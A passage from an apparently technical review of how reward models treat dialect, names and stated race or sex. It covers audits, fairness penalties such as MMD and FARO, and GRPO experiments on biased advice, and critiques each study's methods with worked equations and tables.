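Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews by planting typos only in those that started with a vowel, a feature that should not affect the score. The reward model FsfairX gave one of these reviews −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, also fixing the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to restore the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the estimate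 from the first comparison got worse as they added typos, while the estimate from the second stayed near zero.

FsfairX is also one of the 17 models that Mire and colleagues tested. Since it penalises typos, its effect of 0.71 on the machine-translated texts may come partly from spellings such as "eat otha". Its smaller effect of 0.05 on human-written texts is consistent with this.

Rewriting twice would not necessarily solve the problem for dialect, which Reber and colleagues did not test. Their proof assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in either direction. Suppose the dialect itself lowers the reward by 0.3 points and garbled spelling lowers it by 0.5. If translation into the dialect garbles the spelling and translation back repairs it, rewriting once and rewriting twice both give an effect of 0.8 points. Speakers of the dialect would have to check the texts for garbling, or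 the auditor would have to garble some mainstream texts to the same degree and measure that effect separately.

Translating in both directions still helps find unstable examples. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) starts from 17,479 tweets in the dialect and uses a language model to translate each into mainstream English and back. Three native speakers reviewed 2,000 of the results. For tweets whose back-translation sounded natural to these speakers and kept the original's sentiment label, the language model Gemma-3 gave the mainstream version the same label as the original 87% of the time, versus 85% on the full set. Faulty translation therefore seems to explain little of the disagreement. An audit of reward models could apply the same filter.

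### Dialect in the question

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, put the dialect in the prompt instead of the response. The prompts were 1,200 reasoning problems that speakers of African American Language had rewritten from standard English. Ten newer reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, scored the same correct answer under both versions. For problem $i$ the gap is

$$\Delta r_i = r(x_i^{\text{standard}}, y_i) - r(x_i^{\text{dialect}}, y_i)$$

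The average gap differed significantly from zero in eight of the ten models. Five gave higher scores under the standard version and three under the dialect version. The direction also depended on the task. Across all models, scores were 0.43 points higher under the standard version on coding problems, but higher under the dialect version by 0.08 on logic and 0.14 on planning. The difference on mathematics was not significant. All of these effects were small, with effect sizes no greater than 0.25. One reward model built on a base version of Llama had a gap of 0.41, while a sister model built on the instruction-tuned version had a gap of −0.19.

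It is tempting to conclude that these models would train a chatbot to serve dialect speakers differently, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The test cannot establish that, because the two versions of a problem are different prompts, each with its own arbitrary constant. Gaps that change sign between tasks, and between closely related models, are what one might expect if they partly reflect such constants. An auditor who wants to know whether dialect changes which answer wins needs at least two answers to each problem:

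$$\big[r(x^{\text{standard}}, y_1) - r(x^{\text{standard}}, y_2)\big] - \big[r(x^{\text{dialect}}, y_1) - r(x^{\text{dialect}}, y_2)\big]$$

The constants cancel in this expression, but Yang could not calculate it because the study had only one answer per problem. GRPO would remove the score gaps in the study, just as it removes the overall shift that Demir and colleagues found in Skywork. The gaps therefore matter mainly to someone who compares raw scores across prompts.

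Yang's other test avoids the problem by using a single prompt, "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" The answers were words and word fragments that appeared only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", or only in the standard ones, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Nine of the ten reward models gave higher average scores to the answers from the African American Language texts, with an average effect size of 0.24. This counts against the idea that reward models simply dislike dialect words. But the two lists do not match in meaning, and "Calculate" is a strange answer to that question in any variety of English, so the result is weak evidence of how a model would score two sentences with the same content.

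### Holding information and using it

Yang also tested whether dialect can be detected from a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent text as the model processes it. A simple classifier trained on these numbers correctly identified whether a problem was in standard English or the dialect at least 99% of the time for all nine models tested, compared with 50% for guessing. Splitting the text into single characters, which removes differences in how the two varieties divide into tokens, lowered accuracy somewhat, but never below 86%.

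This does not show that any output depends on dialect. A typical reward model turns its last hidden state $h$ into a score with a weighted sum:

$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

If the two versions of a text have hidden states that differ by $\Delta$, their scores differ by $w \cdot \Delta$, where $w$ is the vector of scoring weights. A classifier can recognise the dialect if $\Delta$ tends to point in a consistent direction. But if $w$ is perpendicular to $\Delta$, the two scores are identical even when the classifier is always right. In the letters example, the model may receive a perfect record of who wrote in dialect, but the score $2q$ doesn't use it.

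Models also need to represent dialect to predict the next word in a text and to follow a request to keep the user's own voice, so finding dialect in a model's hidden states does not show that it affects the score. Inferring that dialect does not affect the score from its absence in the last hidden state is safer. If no linear classifier could identify the dialect from that state better than chance, the scores would have the same distribution in both varieties, because the score is a linear function of the state.

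Showing that a model uses information requires changing that information and observing the output. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* does this with six language models. The researchers averaged the difference between hidden states for matched contexts in the two varieties to get a "dialect direction", then added a multiple of it to the hidden states in four layers while each model ran. The models became more likely to continue African American Language in the same variety, and the improvement was about twice that of the best alternative method. Their outputs therefore respond when hidden states are shifted along this direction, but the size of the shift does not measure how much the models normally rely on it.

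Yang applied the classifiers to language models, not to the ten reward models, so the 99% figure cannot explain the reward gaps. Even a similar figure in a reward model would not prove discrimination. Editing the text and comparing scores under the same prompt is a more direct test.

### Covert prejudice in language models

The best-known evidence on dialect concerns what language models infer about speakers. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 language models text in either African American English or standard English and asked what sort of person would say it. When asked about African Americans by name, most of the models gave favourable descriptions. When given only the dialect, the models produced adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid", which were closer to the stereotypes white American students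 held in the 1930s than to recent ones. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1% of the time.

They also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the explicit descriptions rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The favourability of descriptions based on dialect went from −1.15 to −1.03, which is not a significant change. This comparison is the study's closest evidence on reward models, which are the usual way human feedback enters training. It suggests that the feedback changed how the model describes race explicitly without changing how it responds to dialect. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models, which may differ in other ways.

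Hofmann and colleagues also tested noisy text and other dialects, and found that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain their results. Their evidence about dialect is therefore stronger than the results on machine-translated RewardBench texts. Some of their evidence comes from the same 2,019 pairs of tweets that make up most of the human-written set in the reward-model audit. The language models tended to associate the dialect with worse traits, whereas the reward models differed in which version they scored higher. The traits a model associates with a speaker evidently differ from its score for the text, so an audit cannot use one as a substitute for the other.

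Researchers have since found that the prejudice persists in newer language models, but not always in the same pattern. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate those tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models rated each tweet separately, they tended to rate the dialect version worse, mostly by small or moderate amounts. The gaps grew when a model was given both versions together, with effect sizes for DeepSeek-V3 increasing by about 52% on average. Fine-tuning one model to give both versions the same ratings had mixed results.

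They also found that labelling the dialect often widened the gap, particularly in side-by-side comparisons. The earlier study, which found models more favourable when the group was explicit, named a race rather than a dialect. Developers may have trained their models to be careful about race but not dialect, which could explain the difference. The side-by-side result is a warning for developers who have a model judge two responses at once, but it may not apply to most reward models, which score one response at a time.

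### When the response states the group

Kumar and colleagues made the cue explicit by beginning the response with a statement of the speaker's race or sex. They trained their reward models, which see both responses together, on several public datasets. One consists of legal advice from Reddit, where upvotes determine which comment counts as better.

After training on the legal advice, a model built on Llama 2 chose a response with "I am a woman" over the identical response without it 98.8% of the time. It chose "I am a woman" over "I am a man" in about 90% of cases, and "I am black" over "I am white" in about 79%. The model normally identified the better of two comments 79% of the time, but adding "I am a woman" to the worse one lowered its accuracy by 18 percentage points.

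The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Models trained on Anthropic's comparisons of machine-written responses favoured responses with no statement of identity. They also tended to prefer "I am white." to "I am black.", although the results for race were noisy. The underlying language models had different preferences before any preference training but similar ones after training on the same kind of data, which suggests that the preference data was the main source of the bias. Part of the effect may have nothing to do with which group is named, because a personal remark may be normal in a Reddit comment and odd in a chatbot's answer. That cannot explain why "woman" scores higher than "man", since the two sentences are equally personal.

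Explicit statements clearly can have very large effects, although the measures differ too much for an exact comparison with dialect. Explicit statements are also easier to train against. Kumar and colleagues made three copies of each comparison, put random identity statements in front of the responses, and kept the original labels. After training on these copies, the model chose almost evenly between responses with different statements, and its accuracy fell only slightly. It still strongly preferred responses with no such statement. Training on copies that mentioned only race also reduced the influence of statements about sex, though by less. They tested these retrained models only on explicit statements, so the improvement may not extend to dialect or names.

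The audits of untreated models show that proxies can move a reward model's scores, though not always against the same group. None of the 27 models in the two dialect audits was trained to make its scores invariant to race or dialect. OffsetBias came closest, because its developers tried to remove several known biases, including a preference for longer answers. The effect measured for OffsetBias on machine-translated dialect was 0.68, close to the 0.71 for FsfairX, a model whose biases it was meant to correct.

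## What fairness training has removed from reward models

Several research groups have tried to train sensitivity to race and sex out of reward models, or out of the policies trained with them. Method names such as "counterfactual invariance" and "demographic parity" are a poor guide to what the training enforces, so it is more useful to look at which quantity each method equalises and which groups it compares.

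### A penalty on differences between distributions

Wang and colleagues designed their causal reward model to ignore features that sway annotators without making a response better, such as length, flattery or the mention of a demographic group. Training directly for invariance to such a feature, $Z$, would require a second version of every response that differed only in $Z$. Under their causal diagram, an invariant score is also statistically independent of $Z$, so they enforce that independence instead.

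They measure departures from independence by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For two distributions $P$ and $Q$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \big(\mathbb{E}_{u \sim P}[h(u)] - \mathbb{E}_{v \sim Q}[h(v)]\big)^2$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is a large set of smooth functions of limited size. The measure takes whichever function separates the two averages most. If $\mathcal{H}$ contained only $h(u) = u$, MMD would just compare average scores. With the functions that a Gaussian kernel defines, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In the letters example, the score $2q + 0.75g - 1.5d$ gives both groups the same average, but MMD would still pick up the wider spread of group B's scores.

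Wang and colleagues sort texts into bins by the value of $Z$ and add the discrepancy between every pair of bins to the usual loss:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big] + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\, P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

$P_m(r)$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. This is the unconditional version. The conditional version makes the comparison separately among preferred responses and among rejected ones.

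A reward model can have zero penalty and still treat groups differently. Suppose it scores a warm answer 3 and a blunt list 1 when the prompt names a woman, and reverses the scores when the prompt names a man. Each group then has one 3 and one 1, so the unconditional penalty is zero. If annotators made the same choices as the model, the conditional penalty is zero too. But each answer's score changes by two points when the gender in the prompt is swapped, and a policy trained on these scores will learn to write warmly to women and bluntly to men.

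The penalty can also fall without affecting the policy. The bins contain different prompts, and preference training doesn't determine the constant added to the rewards of all answers to a prompt. Training can therefore bring two bins' rewards closer by shifting these constants, without changing which answer to any prompt scores best.

The method worked well on a feature that the bins captured exactly. Wang and colleagues planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." at the start of the preferred response in 80% of comparisons and of the rejected response in the other 20%. After ordinary training, the phrase appeared in all 50 sampled responses for 92.7% of test prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced that share to 62.6%, and the conditional penalty reduced it to 19.8%.

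Wang and colleagues used crude demographic bins based on explicit keywords. They kept 35,567 samples from Anthropic's preference data that contained a keyword such as "elderly", "woman" or "black", and defined 60 bins from four age categories, three genders and five races. Some assignments are odd, with "gay" and "lesbian" under non-binary and "middle eastern" under white. None of the keywords is a personal name, so the bins don't capture the demographic associations of names such as Lakisha. If the fairness penalty changes how a model scores text containing names, the effect has to generalize from the explicit keywords.

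*GUARD*, a workshop paper, enforces a similar condition by minimising the mutual information between scores and sensitive categories, which is zero exactly when the two are independent. An adversary learns to predict the category from the score while the reward model learns to prevent this. The paper reports nearly neutral results on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two stereotype benchmarks. The warm-and-blunt reward model would also satisfy this condition, because its scores are independent of whether the prompt names a woman or a man.

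### Stated attributes and names in DiscrimEval

Wang and colleagues tested for discrimination with DiscrimEval, the dataset that Tamkin and colleagues built from their 70 yes-or-no decisions. Its explicit version has 9,450 prompts that state race and gender, and its implicit version suggests them with a name. A regression estimates how much each attribute shifts the log-odds of "yes" relative to the log-odds for a 60-year-old white man. A coefficient of 0 means no difference, and one of 1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%.

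The table shows the coefficients for a language model before reinforcement learning and after training with each reward model. Lower values mean less discrimination.

| Coefficient | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward model | Causal, unconditional | Causal, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit gender | 0.003 | 0.032 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Explicit race | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
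| Explicit age | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Explicit average | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Implicit gender | 0.227 | 0.181 | 0.070 | 0.264 |
| Implicit race | 0.251 | 0.230 | 0.213 | 0.181 |
| Implicit age | 0.523 | 0.261 | 0.036 | 0.060 |
| Implicit average | 0.334 | 0.224 | 0.107 | 0.158 |

Both causal versions halved the average explicit coefficient, from 0.018 to 0.009. There was little to remove, since a coefficient of 0.018 shifts a 50% probability by less than half a percentage point. The average implicit coefficient fell from 0.224 to 0.107 with the unconditional penalty. Wang and colleagues report an average of 0.158 for the conditional penalty, but the three coefficients it is based on average 0.168.

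The implicit version conveys race and gender only through the name, but it states age as a number, just as the explicit version does. Part of the fall in the implicit average is therefore not a reduction in proxy effects. With the unconditional penalty, age accounts for 64% of the total improvement across the three attributes, gender for 31% and race for 5%. The average over gender and race alone fell from about 0.21 to 0.14 with the unconditional penalty, and rose to 0.22 with the conditional one.

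The contrast between stated and name-based cues is clearest for race. When the prompt stated race, both penalties reduced the coefficient from 0.016 to 0.002 (about 88%). When only a name suggested race, one penalty reduced the coefficient from 0.230 to 0.213 (7%) and the other to 0.181 (21%). For gender, one penalty lowered the name-based coefficient to 0.070 and the other raised it to 0.264.

Wang and colleagues give no error bars for these figures, although the regression that Tamkin and colleagues designed produces confidence intervals. Differences between training runs matter too. If coefficients typically varied by 0.05 from run to run, three runs of each method would be enough to detect the unconditional penalty's effect on gender, but detecting its effect on race would take about 70. Something besides the kind of cue also seems to affect the results, since the coefficient for age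 before reinforcement learning was 0.015 in one version and 0.523 in the other, even though both versions state age as a number.

In the table, training on explicit keywords removed most of the small effect that stated race had on reward scores, but left most of the larger effect of names that suggest race.

### Reward models that need no list of groups

A method that depends on a list of keywords can miss whatever is not on the list. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, make this criticism of methods that target features chosen in advance. They ask a language model what matters for answering each question, such as accuracy, and have it write better and worse versions of an answer along that dimension. They also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie. With $\Delta$ as the difference between the two scores,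 the usual loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

and it is lowest when $\Delta = 0$. If one of the answers happened to be in African American Language, this would push against a dialect penalty without anyone having listed dialect. It would help only if the training data contained such pairs. Srivastava and colleagues report gains of up to 5.3% on RewardBench, which measures general quality and so cannot settle what happens to proxies.

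*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) separates a text's internal representation into bias-free and spurious variables and trains the reward model only on the bias-free ones. That model had much higher worst-case accuracy than one trained on both sets. A developer using this approach for dialect would still have to check which set contained the dialect information.

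### Equalising how well the model predicts each group

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* calls its method FARO and offers three constraints with familiar names. All of them concern the probability that the reward model gives to the choice a person actually made,

$$p = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Let $S$ be a sensitive attribute such as race, let $U$ be an "unrestricted" one such as education, and let $Y$ be 1 if the model ranks the pair as the person did and 0 otherwise. For any two groups $i$ and $j$, the constraints are:

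$$\text{demographic parity:}\quad \big|\mathbb{E}[p \mid S=i] - \mathbb{E}[p \mid S=j]\big| \le \gamma$$

$$\text{equalised odds:}\quad \big|\mathbb{E}[p \mid S=i, Y=y] - \mathbb{E}[p \mid S=j, Y=y]\big| \le \kappa$$

$$\text{counterfactual fairness:}\quad \big|\mathbb{E}[p \mid S=i, U=k] - \mathbb{E}[p \mid S=j, U=k]\big| \le \mu$$

During training, each constraint has a multiplier that grows for as long as the model violates that constraint, which increases the penalty. FARO compares every group with one reference group instead of all pairs to save computation.

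The third constraint compares different people who share a value of $U$, so it is conditional parity. It uses no causal model and makes no comparison with what would have happened to the same person in another group, so despite its name, it does not provide causal counterfactual fairness.

"Demographic parity" is also misleading here, because the constraint equalises how well the model predicts people's choices and not the scores that different texts receive. Suppose annotators in both groups choose a mainstream English answer over an equally good one in dialect 80% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices gives the mainstream answer a lead of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ points. For both groups, the average of $p$ is

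$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

All three constraints hold exactly, and the dialect penalty is untouched.

The "equalised odds" constraint can also be satisfied by a model that is much less accurate for one group, because $Y$ here records whether the model was right, whereas in the usual definition it is the true outcome. Suppose a model ranks 90% of group A's pairs correctly and 60% of group B's. It satisfies the constraint if, in both groups, $p$ averages 0.8 when the model is right and 0.3 when it is wrong, even though its error rate is four times as high for group B.

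Enforcing one fairness constraint can leave others violated. In a test on census data about employment, training for demographic parity reduced the parity gap from 0.037 to 0.007 but barely changed the gap in equalised odds, which went from 0.112 to 0.111.

### What the BBQ results can show

The main experiment trains reward models on PRISM, whose raters described their own backgrounds, and tests them on BBQ, a set of questions about people from different groups. Some questions are ambiguous because the text doesn't contain the answer. For example, a question might describe two people and ask which one committed a crime, without saying who did. A model that picks the person who fits a stereotype gets a higher bias score, and zero means no bias. The table shows the scores on ambiguous questions.

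| Language model | Original model | FARO, demographic parity | FARO, equalised odds | FARO, "counterfactual" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Bias fell in all nine cases, and accuracy never dropped by more than two points. But the comparison is with the original language model, not with an ordinary reward model trained on the same PRISM ratings, so the drop in bias may come from those ratings rather than from the constraints.

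The training groups also differ from the test groups. The constraints equalise accuracy across the people who rated answers, while BBQ measures stereotypes about the people in its questions. Predicting Black and white raters equally well doesn't obviously make a model less likely to assume that a Black person in a story is the criminal. The reductions under equalised odds might be smaller because that constraint is weak, but this is a guess because the baseline is missing.

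In a second test, reward models chose among ten responses to prompts that mention various identities. An automatic classifier rated the chosen responses as less toxic. But a nontoxic response can still give one group worse advice.

### Does a fairer reward make a fairer policy?

A reward model usually affects people through the policy that learns from it. Under the standard objective, the best policy's odds between two responses to the same prompt are

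$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

Dividing by $\beta$ can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. If two responses start out equally likely and one loses 0.3 points for its dialect, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy produces that response about 5% of the time. Training stops short of this optimum, so the effect will usually be weaker.

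*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (FARO) includes a theorem that a policy trained on a FARO reward is at least as fair as one trained on an ordinary reward, apart from a small error term. The proof starts from the fact that a larger reward gap between two responses produces a larger gap in their probabilities. The paper then infers that a smaller disparity between groups in the reward must produce a smaller one in the policy.

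That inference fails, because the policy also depends on the starting model. Suppose members of each group always prefer one particular answer. The starting model gives group A its preferred answer half the time and group B only 10% of the time. An ordinary reward model puts the preferred answer ahead by 2 points for A and 4 for B, and a fair one puts it ahead by 3 for both. With $\beta = 1$, the best policies give the preferred answer this often:

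| Reward model | Group A's $p$ | Group B's $p$ | Group A gets its preferred answer | Group B gets its preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (leads of 2 and 4) | 0.88 | 0.98 | 88% | 86% |
| Fair (leads of 3 and 3) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 95% | 69% |

The fair reward has no disparity between the groups, but the policy it produces has a gap of 26 percentage points. The ordinary reward model's larger lead for group B had compensated for the starting model's neglect of that group. This example shows only that the theorem isn't true in general. Fairer rewards may still produce fairer policies in most practical cases.

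FARO's other result about policies is a limit on how much worse a disparity can get. If $\Delta$ is the largest gap between groups, measured in probabilities, then

$$\Delta(\pi) \le \Delta(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

A limit of this kind doesn't guarantee any improvement, and it stops being informative once the divergence reaches 0.5. At that point the square root is 1, and a gap between two probabilities can never exceed 1.

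The FARO experiments used the reward models to pick multiple-choice answers or rerank finished responses. They did not train a policy on the reward models, so they do not show whether the transfer happens in practice.

### How a small preference grows during training

Demir and colleagues did train policies, and they left the reward model as it was. Simple algebra separates Skywork's general preference for white and male prompts from the bonus it gave responses under the prompt they were written for. Responses written for the white prompt scored 0.331 higher under the white prompt than under the Black one. For responses written for the Black prompt, the difference was 0.153. If $c$ is the general preference for the white prompt and $b$ is the bonus for a response's own prompt, then

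$$c + b = 0.331, \qquad c - b = 0.153$$

which gives $c \approx 0.24$ and $b \approx 0.09$. For gender the two differences were 0.379 and 0.088, so $c \approx 0.23$ and $b \approx 0.15$.

GRPO cancels $c$, which is the same for every response to a prompt, but not the bonus, which varies between responses. It can even magnify the bonus. If two responses to a prompt score 2.00 and 2.09 and differ only in how far they cater to the user's race, dividing by the standard deviation turns the scores into advantages of −1 and +1, just as it would if the gap were ten points. In real groups of responses, differences in quality will usually outweigh such a small gap, but the bonus pushes in the same direction on every such prompt.

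Demir and colleagues measured the bonus only on responses that contained no demographic word to swap, so Skywork must have been reacting to implicit cues, such as topic or tone.

### Matching rewards under the same prompt

Their remedy is to penalise the policy when its responses to two versions of a prompt earn different rewards. Let $x$ and $x'$ be prompts that differ only in the group they name, and let $\mu$ and $\mu'$ be the average rewards of the policy's responses to each. The simplest version minimises

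$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu - \mu')^2$$

The gradient with respect to the policy's parameters $\theta$ is $(\mu - \mu')(\nabla_\theta \mu - \nabla_\theta \mu')$. A standard identity for policy gradients gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mu = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

so each response to $x$ enters with a weight equal to the gap times its own reward. Demir and colleagues turn this into a correction to the usual training reward. For response $i$ to prompt $x$, it is

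$$-\alpha\,(\bar{r}_{-i} - \bar{r}')(r_i - \bar{r}_{-i})$$

where $\bar{r}_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other responses to $x$, $\bar{r}'$ is the average for $x'$, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the correction. Leaving response $i$ out of the average prevents it from influencing the estimated gap that then determines its own weight. If the other responses to $x$ average 3, the responses to $x'$ average 2.5, and response $i$ scores 4, then with $\alpha = 0.1$ the correction is −0.05. The best responses for the favoured group lose a little credit, and the best ones for the other group gain some.

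This version has the familiar flaw that $\mu$ and $\mu'$ come from different prompts, so the gap between them includes arbitrary constants. It would also penalise the harmless 0.24. Demir and colleagues therefore rewrite each response for the other group, using a word-swapping rule $\tau$, and compare the two sets of responses under one prompt at a time:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2$$

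Here $y$ is a response to $x$ and $y'$ is a response to $x'$. Adding a constant to every score under $x$ raises both averages in the first bracket equally, so the constant cancels. The expression therefore measures whether the advice a woman receives would score as well as the advice a man receives if both had been written for the same person.

This is a better measure than the others in this section, but it covers only average rewards. If the reward model rates a cautious plan and an ambitious one equally, the policy can give women the cautious plan and men the ambitious one without penalty.

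They also tried matching the policy's next-word probabilities under the two prompts, and averaging a response's scores under both. Averaging doesn't penalise inconsistency, since scores of 10 and 2 have a higher average than 5 and 5.

### Ordinary training increased bias, and the remedies slowed it

Demir and colleagues wanted to start with as little bias as possible, so they fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 prompts, using conversations that made no reference to people. They then trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps using Skywork's scores, with or without a remedy. Three language models judged whether the advice, assumed competence and tone of the open-ended responses would have been the same for the other group, and whether the responses made uninvited remarks about the user's group.

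The starting model was even-handed but unhelpful. Ordinary GRPO made it more helpful but also more biased. The resulting model had the largest gap on DiscrimEval, the lowest accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment, and the lowest ratings from the judges. All the remedies slowed the growth of bias without preventing it. Matching rewards under the same prompt led to the best ratings, with little loss of general quality.

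When a man and a woman each asked a model trained on averaged scores to explain fixed-rate and variable-rate mortgages, only the answer to the woman added that women often prefer fixed rates and called them the safer choice. A model trained with ordinary GRPO warned about racial disparities in care when advising on a Medicare plan for a Black grandmother, but not for a white grandmother. The judges gave the Medicare pair 47 out of 100, compared with 95 for the model trained with matched rewards. The mortgage answer is a clear failure, but the Medicare warning is more debatable because some families would find it useful.

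After correcting for chance, the judges agreed with one another only moderately on these prompts (weighted kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement). Averaging over many responses reduces this noise but would not correct a bias the judges share.

The increase in bias is consistent with part of the earlier table. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, training with an ordinary reward model raised average explicit bias from 0.007 to 0.018 but lowered average implicit bias from 0.334 to 0.224. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always amplify every kind of bias.

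### Three labels and a word-swapping rule

Demir and colleagues do not want every answer to ignore the user's group, so they gave each of their 2,582 prompt pairs one of three labels:

- Invariant (1,737 pairs): both versions should receive the same advice in the same tone, as with cooking instructions for a Black or a white user.
- Dependent (379 pairs): the attribute changes what a correct answer contains, as in a request for notable female or male filmmakers.
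- Agnostic (466 pairs): either approach is reasonable, as with advice before a blind date.

A language model assigned the labels under a policy that the researchers wrote with domain experts. In further experiments, they trained on invariant and dependent prompts together and applied the remedies only to the invariant pairs. The judges still preferred these models to the one trained with ordinary GRPO on both kinds of pair. On DiscrimEval, though, the gap grew as large as under ordinary GRPO. The model trained with matched rewards was also less accurate than the ordinary GRPO model on questions where a difference between groups matters.

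Where the labels indicate that the policy should be indifferent, it learns to ignore the differences that the word-swapping rule creates. The rule swaps only explicit words, so it leaves names and other implicit cues unchanged.

In responses, this omission does limited harm and may help. If an answer for a Black user recommends a programme for Black savers without using the word "Black", the rule leaves the recommendation in place. The answer will probably score worse under the white prompt, so the objective will discourage it.

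The omission matters much more in prompts. The training pairs vary only explicit descriptions, so training never pairs otherwise identical requests from Lakisha and Emily, or the same question in two dialects, and the objective doesn't penalise the policy for answering them differently. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that a language model could rewrite names and subtler cues, but they chose fixed rules because training has to rewrite every sampled response, which would take a lot of computation with a language model. A language model could also introduce demographic changes of its own.

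Their appendices contain some separate results for names. They evaluated the explicit and implicit versions of DiscrimEval separately but report gaps only for explicit descriptions. For BBQ, they report results for prompts with group labels and prompts with names. After training on invariant pairs alone, every model, including the one trained with ordinary GRPO, was less biased than the starting model on ambiguous questions with both kinds of prompt. The differences between methods were small compared with the variation from one checkpoint to the next.

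The BBQ result is weak evidence about names, because BBQ did not detect the harm that ordinary GRPO had done to open-ended answers. A model can choose the right option in a multiple-choice question and still write stereotyped advice. FARO's results rely heavily on BBQ, so they are weaker evidence too.

### The missing experiment

None of these research groups trained a reward model under each fairness standard and tested them all on the same proxies. Their experiments differ in base model, training data, benchmark and how they define protected groups, so their figures cannot be ranked. None of the researchers measured a dialect penalty both before and after fairness training.

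To compare swap invariance, equal results and justified proxies directly, researchers would train an ordinary reward model and one model for each criterion, all starting with the same base model and preference data. They would train the swap-invariance model on added copies of the comparisons with the group words exchanged. They would penalise the equal-results model for differences between groups, either in its scores or in its agreement with users' choices, and report which of the two they used. They would train the justified-proxies model on added pairs that differ only in a cue such as dialect, labelled as ties unless the user's request gives a reason to prefer one version.

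Researchers would then test all four models on the same explicit mentions of the protected attribute, names, neighbourhoods and dialect rewrites, and have speakers of the dialect check the rewrites. They should compare scores only between responses to the same prompt, so that the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores cancels.

The most informative result would be the dialect penalty of the reward model trained for swap invariance, because it would show what happens when a developer enforces invariance only to the explicit words. If the penalty rose, as it did from 1.5 to 2.05 in the letters example, that would suggest the model was using dialect as a partial substitute for the forbidden word. No change would suggest that annotators had been reacting to the dialect itself.

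The researchers should also train a policy on each reward model, since a fairer reward doesn't guarantee a fairer policy, and repeat every run to get error bars. Demir and colleagues' policies each took about 30 hours to train on three GPUs. At that rate, training three policies for each of the four reward models would take about 1,100 GPU-hours, a small amount of compute for any company that trains chatbots.
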